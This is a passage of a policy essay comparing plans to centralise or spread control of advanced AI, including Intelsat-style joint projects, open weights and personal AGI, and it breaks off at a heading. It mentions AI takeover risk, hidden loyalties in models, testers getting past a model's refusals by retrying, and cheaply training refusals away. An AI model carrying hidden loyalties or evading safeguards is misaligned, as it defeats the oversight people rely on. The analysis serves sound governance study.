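The case for distribution has so far assumed that people who have AI also have power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a coup, a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by AI systems.

In their account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. AI could outcompete people in almost all of these roles, and even as artists or companions. Managers or ministers who kept people on anyway would lose out to those who used AI instead. Institutions could then grow without keeping people prosperous, and would have less reason to try.

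Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that had replaced their workers would have more money to spend on influencing policy and public opinion, and succeeding would make them richer still.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the effect of advanced AI with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with a lot of oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated, healthy workers pay more tax, whereas one funded by oil can leave its people poor and still pay its army. Drago and Laine fear that AI would give every government and large company an income that depends as little on ordinary people as oil income does.

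Wide access does not prevent this and can even speed it up. If everyone had a free AI that translated perfectly, translators would have the tool, but their clients would no longer need them. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* raises the related possibility that a developer gives wide access to its AI and still captures almost all the economic benefit. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, describes the underlying problem as capital replacing labour when far fewer people own capital than can work. Those who own the chips and data centres would gain the bargaining power that workers lost.

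One reply is that democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners no longer earn wages, yet they vote, and governments are very attentive to them. This shows that political rights can protect people who lack economic power, at least for a time. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials count their votes and enforce the results. If almost nobody worked and AI systems ran the government, those protections would be weaker.

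Norway offers some hope that people can escape a resource curse. It was already a democracy when oil companies found its large reserves in 1969, and it put much of its oil revenue into a public fund now worth more than $250,000 per citizen. A country could similarly own a share of its data centres or AI companies and pay the income to everyone. Unlike free access to a chatbot, this would give people a claim on the wealth that replaced their wages. They would still depend on the government to honour that claim, so they would need a way to remove a government that didn't.

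Drago and Laine propose three ways to make such a situation less likely. The first is to protect society against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. The second is to spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and the third is to strengthen democratic institutions. The second would be the hardest to sustain, because a company will prefer an AI that helps its accountants only while accountants with AI do better or cheaper work than AI alone.

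Centralising AI would not solve the problem either. A single authority could choose to keep people in jobs and public office even when machines were more efficient, but nobody could make it do so. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore supports securing people's votes and a share of ownership while they still have bargaining power, more than it supports either centralising or distributing AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins.

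## Proposals for a single or joint project

Several researchers have drafted agreements under which governments would build superintelligence together and divide control of it beforehand. Others would have one government build it alone. Bostrom has instead proposed leaving development to companies and spreading their ownership.

### A national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government would have given long contracts to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the programme would have resembled defence procurement more than a government laboratory. The recommendation did not specify who would hold the model weights or use the results.

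Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described something more drastic that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers in a secure facility and the AI companies as contractors. In another chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", he wants America to lead because he expects the leader in superintelligence to have a decisive military advantage, and thinks democracies need a "healthy lead" to have any margin for error.

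Congress never set up the commission's programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to build AI tools for science at the Department of Energy. The frontier developers are still separate companies, although the government has gained a good deal of power over their releases. Aschenbrenner's date has not yet passed.

### An allied partnership

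In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His main model is the F-35 fighter, which an American contractor developed with money and parts from allied countries. Countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

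America's allies would probably have no vote. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks the US government would reject any rule that could cause deadlock or let other countries outvote it. It would consult its partners, whose influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. They have some leverage because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories produce the best chips, but countries that rely on America for their defence might not dare to use it.

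The partnership would start with one pilot training run and grow with each generation of chips. People in member countries could use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights, adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares distributing the weights to sending low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. Inspectors would find it harder to detect stolen weights than stolen uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

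Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would pass them on when it moved to the next generation. The plan would not ban rival companies, which could still train smaller models or build on the shared one. Belfield ranks this plan above both private and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project for security and last for feasibility.

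### A laboratory with exclusive rights

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed up would ban all other advanced AI development, fund the consortium together and share the benefits. Companies could continue to make narrow systems. The proposal does not address how governments would agree on the ban or enforce it.

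MAGIC resembles the draft treaty banning superintelligence, but exempts one laboratory. The exemption makes agreement harder in one respect. A country has to believe that nobody else is cheating, as it would under a complete ban, and also that the laboratory will never favour some members over others, even after it has built something that could overpower them all.

### How Intelsat worked

The research group Forethought has made the most detailed proposal for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history.

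In the early 1960s the United States could have built a communications satellite network alone. But it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private system that would serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

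Members invested money, paid for the service and earned a return. COMSAT hired other companies to build the satellites, and members had free access to the technical data. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes depended on expected use. The US began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 points between them, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

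The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the US share of the vote could not exceed 40 per cent and COMSAT gave up its role as manager.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He keeps the small founding group, the weighted votes, the private contractors and the promise to renegotiate. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains, allies would have a real say over a few decisions, while the US would run the project day to day.

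The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it is central to chipmaking, to make China more likely to join.

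The US would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that obeyed the rules without joining would receive 10 per cent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to new members and companies. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the limits on what it may value, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

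This rule doesn't settle whether non-voting shares count towards the total. The founders together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, and companies that buy shares get no vote. Suppose that companies bought the whole 23 per cent and that countries outside the project did not vote either. If the non-voting shares still counted, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. If they didn't, America would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent, and the only check on it would be the need for six founders' support. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong.

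The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with fuller notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two of three countries recover a key, a computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each country one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone fits every possible key. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

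Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, and would have to show that the resulting model could do little to automate AI research. This threshold is ten times the level at which S. 2938 would require testing and a thousand times the draft treaty's upper limit. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit could buy access to some of its models and would receive part of the profits. Countries that did not keep to it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

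The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, but thinks this would be worthwhile because a project far ahead of everyone else could stop for a few months when stopping mattered most.

He has since grown more hesitant. In the fuller notes, he now thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is more likely to be fairly muted, and companies are more likely to solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

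### Spreading ownership instead

In Bostrom's plan, "Open Global Investment", one or more companies would build AGI under rules set by their governments, and people all over the world could buy shares. Governments would promise not to seize the companies, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. Countries could add international agreements where they wanted them. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect, but more practical than a new Manhattan Project or Intelsat, particularly if AGI is only a few years away, because most of the institutions it needs already exist.

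However, most of the world's people could not afford a meaningful stake. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the figure in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, 1 per cent of a company would cost $20 billion, which a rich country's pension fund could afford. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government's promise not to take over the company when it would have most reason to do so. One critic objected that the plan does nothing about a company that uses its AGI to seize power. The reply was that governments would regulate the company as they regulate others, but this is convincing only if governments remain more powerful than the company.

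The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Members | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Who may use the results | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | The US, perhaps with close allies | The US government | The government or its contractors | Not settled | Companies become contractors |
| Allied partnership | The US, democratic allies, leading companies | The US, after consulting the others | A central site, perhaps also licensed organisations | People in member countries | They wait longer for the best chips |
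| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Member countries jointly | The consortium | Signatories share the benefits | Members ban them |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with others free to join | Weighted votes, with 52% for the US | Founders, each with part of the key | Members, and outsiders who obey the limits | They need approval for large training runs |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Company boards and shareholders, within the law | The companies | Customers | They may compete |

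### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether merging the Western projects would be a good idea. They examine how a merger would affect racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. The merger would also remove rivals that check each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

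The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose the US is two years from superhuman AI and China is three. If pooling everyone's chips saved the Americans six months, their lead would grow from 12 months to 18, and they could spend a year on safety and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories. If that saved it nine months, the American lead would shrink to nine months. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

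A rival could respond with force too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers. They expect countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to their report, prefers restraint by both the US and China, and points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation. A single national project would alarm rivals the most and be the easiest to target. An allied one might worry China a little less, as Belfield argues, because a dozen governments would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret.

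### Security of the weights

A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to spend on each and better access to government help. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and might start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project could employ more people and occupy more buildings than several small ones combined, which would give thieves more ways in.

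If three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent. A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below that, even if it attracted much more serious attacks. One reader of the analysis objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If one company had a 30 per cent risk and the other two only 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one theft would be 37 per cent, nearly all of it from the careless company. A government could address this by setting a high minimum security standard, but it would have to enforce the standard at every company.

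Such a standard would be expensive and unpleasant. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from level 1 to 5, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop most criminal gangs. Keeping out a determined state requires level 4 or 5. At secure government sites, staff may have to undergo intrusive vetting, get permission to travel, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Companies would lose recruits and time, so none is likely to adopt the standard unless its competitors must do so too.

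Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China. China has the skill to attack a well-defended project, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to attack.

### Why the verdict is uncertain

They are most confident about the effect on power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to spot and expose wrongdoing, including secret loyalties in its models. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A government has limited attention, so it would become more closely entangled with one project than with five.

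A merged project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it from lobbying politicians or buying up the media. But competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would sell them only because of a policy, which its leaders could later reverse. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no design that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its restraints once it became powerful enough.

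They therefore think a merger would probably be harmful. It would greatly concentrate power, and they doubt that it would do much to prevent an AI takeover or keep America ahead, since China would speed up in response. They call this a best guess, but say that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They would change their view if governments could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to slow a race between companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Their view also relies on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe.

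Several readers disputed that last assumption. They argued that if an AI takes over, it hardly matters how fairly people shared power beforehand, so someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 50 per cent should care much more about safety than about monopoly. Others, echoing Bostrom's urn analogy, argued that each extra project is another chance to build a disastrous system. This is a serious objection, but it favours a merger only if the merged project would be more careful than the companies it replaced.

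Another objection was that a merger might greatly slow AI down, which some readers would welcome. They cited nuclear fusion, where progress stalled after funding went to a few large projects. Others replied that fusion research may have centralised because the problem was hard, so the example is weak evidence. Another reader pointed out that Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several at the same date, although the danger depends more on how capable the systems are. If one project moves faster, it will have less time to prepare for the hardest security problems.

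Some objections concerned who would be in charge. One reader had stopped weighing the advantages of an American project because he expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers. His objection is about particular people, but any plan for a single project has to allow for a bad appointment, whereas separate companies would not all get the same bad leader.

Supporters of a merger sometimes reply that it will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer or the leader will pull away from the rest. Hadshar and Davidson argue instead that two developers can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that the law could stop a leader from getting too far ahead. For example, the law could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute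 of its best model. Effective compute currently grows tenfold a year, so competitors would be at most about a year behind.

They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a merger. In one compromise, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. In another, the companies would stay separate but have to seek a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

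### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from a more extreme possibility, in which an intelligence explosion is so large and fast that the first project to build AGI soon has a superintelligence nobody else can resist. Whoever governed the project would then in effect govern the world, even if they had not meant to.

If so, the project's voting rules would be something like a world constitution. Company boards were never designed for that, so the note argues for governments instead. It favours several governments over one because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It favours democracies partly because the US would be unlikely to give up power to a world assembly, and partly because of public opinion. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way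 to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

Another argument for stopping at democracies is less convincing. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while including the rest of the world multiplies it by only about another ten or a hundred. The note concludes that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from the first step. But the second step adds more than seven billion people, who might reasonably object to an arrangement that treats them as negligible.

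The coalition would be temporary because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and AI might later help people do it better. MacAskill's draft requires permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Votes would be fixed until then, since a country might otherwise multiply its population with digital citizens to win elections. Outsiders would receive large benefits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or bomb the data centres. The note considers only one scenario and does not claim that such a coalition is best overall.

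### Holding the project to its promises

Past joint projects give reason to doubt such promises. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but after the war the United States refused to share the bomb with them. The United States did keep its promise to renegotiate Intelsat, but by then its technical lead was widely expected to shrink, and it needed other countries' cooperation to run a worldwide network. A country with a superintelligence might expect its lead to grow and need its partners less over time.

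MacAskill therefore relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centres with a kill switch. Since the US might not accept that, he suggests in his notes that each founder could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

That alternative would be a weak deterrent. If the others destroyed their half, the US would keep the rest, and at tenfold annual growth in effective compute, losing half sets a developer back by less than four months. Cutting off the supply of new chips would hurt the US more, but only for as long as it needed those chips. The divided key protects weights only in storage. The chips need usable weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might find a way to copy them.

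A safeguard built into the AI itself could last longer. The draft would forbid training the system to be loyal to any one country or person, so that it might refuse to help a member betray the others. This would require alignment methods that work and inspectors who can verify the result, and neither exists yet. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

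AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, uses a similar threat without a joint laboratory. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, under what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Having more holders would make it harder for any one member to leave with the only copy, but many more would have to keep the agreement.

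### Keeping the options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy avoids choosing a plan for now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its seven possible strategies for the United States:

| Strategy | What the US would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress other countries' projects |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from accidents |
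| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt that inspectors can verify |
| Deterrence | Stop its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign projects |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid trial and error produce safety |

The best choice depends on how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress a project that breaks the rules. For example, dominance becomes more tempting if a decisive advantage is possible, and only coercion could enforce a halt if countries can't agree to hold back.

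Since nobody knows the answers, RAND recommends spending money now on things that would help in several cases, including safety research, better information about who has how much computing power, technology for checking that countries keep agreements, and plans for emergencies. Two other RAND papers take a similar approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues for enough stability between competitors for people to build a society in which they keep meaningful control over their lives.

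Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the US is currently following the acceleration strategy, and compares it to improving a car's engine without fitting brakes or seatbelts. He is not a neutral judge, since many of the alternatives would apply to his company. But the comparison fits, because federal law sets no binding safety standards for frontier developers, though some states have passed their own.

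Extra spending can't fully make up for waiting, because some options may expire. Allies can bargain for a share in a joint project while America needs their chips and nobody has a superintelligence, but they may have little to offer afterwards. Some preparations also undermine others, since China would have less reason to trust a partner visibly preparing to suppress its projects. Verification technology is among the safest investments, because a moratorium, a consortium with China and MacAskill's limits on training would all need it.

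## Proposals for broad and graded access

A joint project would need governments to agree, whereas a company can widen access to its AI at any time. OpenAI and Meta both promise everyone very capable AI, as a service they would run. Others propose publishing model weights, letting the rest of the world catch up after each advance, strengthening society's defences, or reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted people.

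### OpenAI's "personal AGI"

In April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI, the first of which is "Democratization". He means that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, though his essay doesn't describe any such process. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) named giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" as one of the company's three main goals.

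They compare AI with electricity, which transformed rural American life as power lines spread. But a power company can't see what its customers plug in, and in most of America it must serve everyone in its area at prices a regulator approves. OpenAI, by contrast, can refuse requests and has no general duty to serve anyone.

OpenAI also has far too few chips for this goal. Chan and colleagues roughly estimated that its chips could do the work of 20 million full-time AI researchers, or one for every 400 people. If everyone shared them equally, each person would get a little over a minute of an AGI's working day. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, providing one full-time AGI per person would take more than two and a half years, even if OpenAI kept no compute for its own research.

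OpenAI will certainly keep some AI for its own use, because one of its three goals is an automated AI researcher. If that research produced a superintelligence inside OpenAI, a customer with a personal AGI would have much weaker AI than OpenAI. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, which might limit this gap. Altman also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' "empowerment" for resilience.

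The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the April essay presents only two options, power for a few companies or power for the people, and omits a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain the central provider and still say it is decentralising AI. This is a fair criticism of that essay. The June plan says that many companies and countries should be able to build AI and hold power, but its concrete goal for the public is still access.

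### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg promises each person a superintelligence, not just an AGI. His July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, contrasts this with a future in which a central system does all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output".

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg illustrates the idea with a court case. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are today. However, Meta would offer a free version of its AI and sell extra computing power by auction. A landlord who bought a thousand times as much computing power as a tenant might have a much better lawyer, even though both used the same model.

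Zuckerberg also expects access to be unequal, with those who defend society having more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public release.

Users would direct their agents, but Meta would run them. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user tells the agent. At the time of his essay, Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction, though it had recently added an incognito mode, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He says he shouldn't be the only person deciding how to release superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This check is weak because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace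 directors who opposed him.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* supports the aim of empowering individuals but objects that "access is not power", because an agent from one of the world's largest platforms doesn't give its user control over AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejects Meta's whole approach. He told Fortune (2026) that it leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to pause advanced AI and encourage controllable tools instead.

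Meta has since published model weights, which it can't take back. In April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only as a service. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, as Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights.

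Under the licence, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products, and everyone must follow Meta's rules on acceptable use (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Meta still keeps the weights of its best models private. Days before the October release, it announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it offers only as a service. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2, although Meta had already released version 1.3. This fits the 2025 letter, in which Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open.

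### What open weights add

A company that holds a model's weights can run the model without relying on its developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its own customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba and has paid it nothing, and the models would still work if Alibaba closed.

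This independence also prevents a developer from correcting a mistake. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who later finds better safeguards can't add them to every copy. A recall would have to reach every private hard drive holding the model, and anyone who kept a copy could make more.

Training away a model's refusals may cost only a few thousand dollars in computing, and some users won't need to do it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

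How dangerous this is depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The estimates from 2026 vary:

| Test | Published | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | May | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | July | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks | July | up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | October | 6 to 7 months |

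The October result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

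All these tests compare open models with closed models that the testers could use. Frontier developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between open models and the actual frontier is larger than the tests show.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. But defenders can use such models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

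### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear that AI will be harder to remove, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

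They also warn about dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that replacing one such model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. China also can't withdraw a model that companies have already downloaded, but it could stop supplying new ones, which would hurt companies that need to keep up with competitors. A model could also contain a hidden loyalty or security flaw, which would be dangerous wherever the model ran.

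The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting an American open-weight programme, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Zuckerberg also wants American open models to lead, but he opposes restricting foreign ones, which he says would leave people with worse AI and fewer suppliers. His position suits Meta, which publishes open models and would like fewer rules on how it trains them. The chairs' narrower restrictions seem easier to defend than a general ban, since a hidden flaw in a power station's software could harm people who never chose that software.

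### Why falling costs don't close the gap

People may eventually get today's best AI cheaply even if nobody publishes its weights. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Prices have recently fallen faster than this. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score through a developer's service has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023, though some of that drop came from competition between suppliers. They expect "cognitive industrialisation", in which the work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity with many interchangeable suppliers.

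The same fall in costs helps frontier developers, however. If a household spends $1,000 on AI in ten years and a company still spends $1 billion, the household could do what costs $1 billion today. But the company could still do a million times as much computing as the household. If the company's budget had grown, the household would be even further behind.

Whether this matters depends on the task. A person who wants help with a tax return or a diagnosis needs AI that is good enough, even if someone else has better AI. But in a lawsuit, a financial market or a cyberattack, the outcome depends on what the other side has. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for such contests, where people may still need frontier models, and both attackers and defenders may respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it. Falling costs could therefore spread most of the practical benefits of AI without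 making power more equal.

### A gradual route to personal AI

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), by the blogger Michael Dickens, proposes a way to keep the gap between a developer's newest model and the models everyone else has from becoming dangerous. The developer would give everyone a smart assistant well short of superintelligence, then build a slightly better model that still couldn't defeat all the old ones combined. It would then give everyone the new model and repeat the process. Dickens would prefer to pause frontier development and offers the plan only as a contingency.

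The small steps are meant to discourage a company from keeping a superintelligence to itself. If it withheld a slightly better model, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working.

A simple model shows how small the steps might have to be. Suppose that the side with more effective compute wins, that the leading developer has a share *s* of the world's computing power, and that its new model does *k* times as much with each chip as everyone else's. The developer can defeat everyone else if *s* × *k* is greater than 1 − *s*, so *k* must stay below (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*:

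| Developer's share of computing power | Improvement must stay below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19-fold |
| 10% | 9-fold |
| 20% | 4-fold |
| 50% | no improvement is safe |

The plan therefore works much better if no developer has a large share of the chips. The rest of the world would also have to notice the danger and act together, which is a lot to assume. And people's assistants would have to run on machines that the leading developer doesn't control, because otherwise it could begin a conflict by switching them off.

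Zuckerberg raises a similar problem. He says that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much from each unit of computing power, and could then outmatch everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's chips. In the model above, about 1 per cent of them would be enough. He proposes that companies devote a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But if four-fifths went to people and a fifth to a self-improving AI, that AI would outmatch them once it was more than four times as efficient, unless people's assistants received the same improvements.

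Dickens concludes that his plan would need an international agreement to keep progress slow, with monitored chips and a way to shut down a developer that broke the rules. It might therefore be no easier to arrange than a pause, and would be riskier. He also does not think small steps would help if attacking turned out to be much easier than defending.

He also discusses two less obvious problems. One is that personal AI would protect only those who had it. Most sentient beings are animals, and those such as factory-farmed chickens won't have it. Digital minds, if they can suffer, might be just as badly off. A single authority could neglect both groups too, so this is more a reason to protect them separately under any plan than an argument for centralisation.

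The other problem is that many superintelligent agents with conflicting goals might fight wars, take revenge or threaten to torture others to get their way, and some might carry out their threats. This risk is speculative, but Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address it. He expects competing agents to check one another much as companies and citizens do now. But companies and citizens compete under laws that a government can enforce against all of them, and a government might be unable to enforce laws against agents stronger than itself.

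### Defensive acceleration

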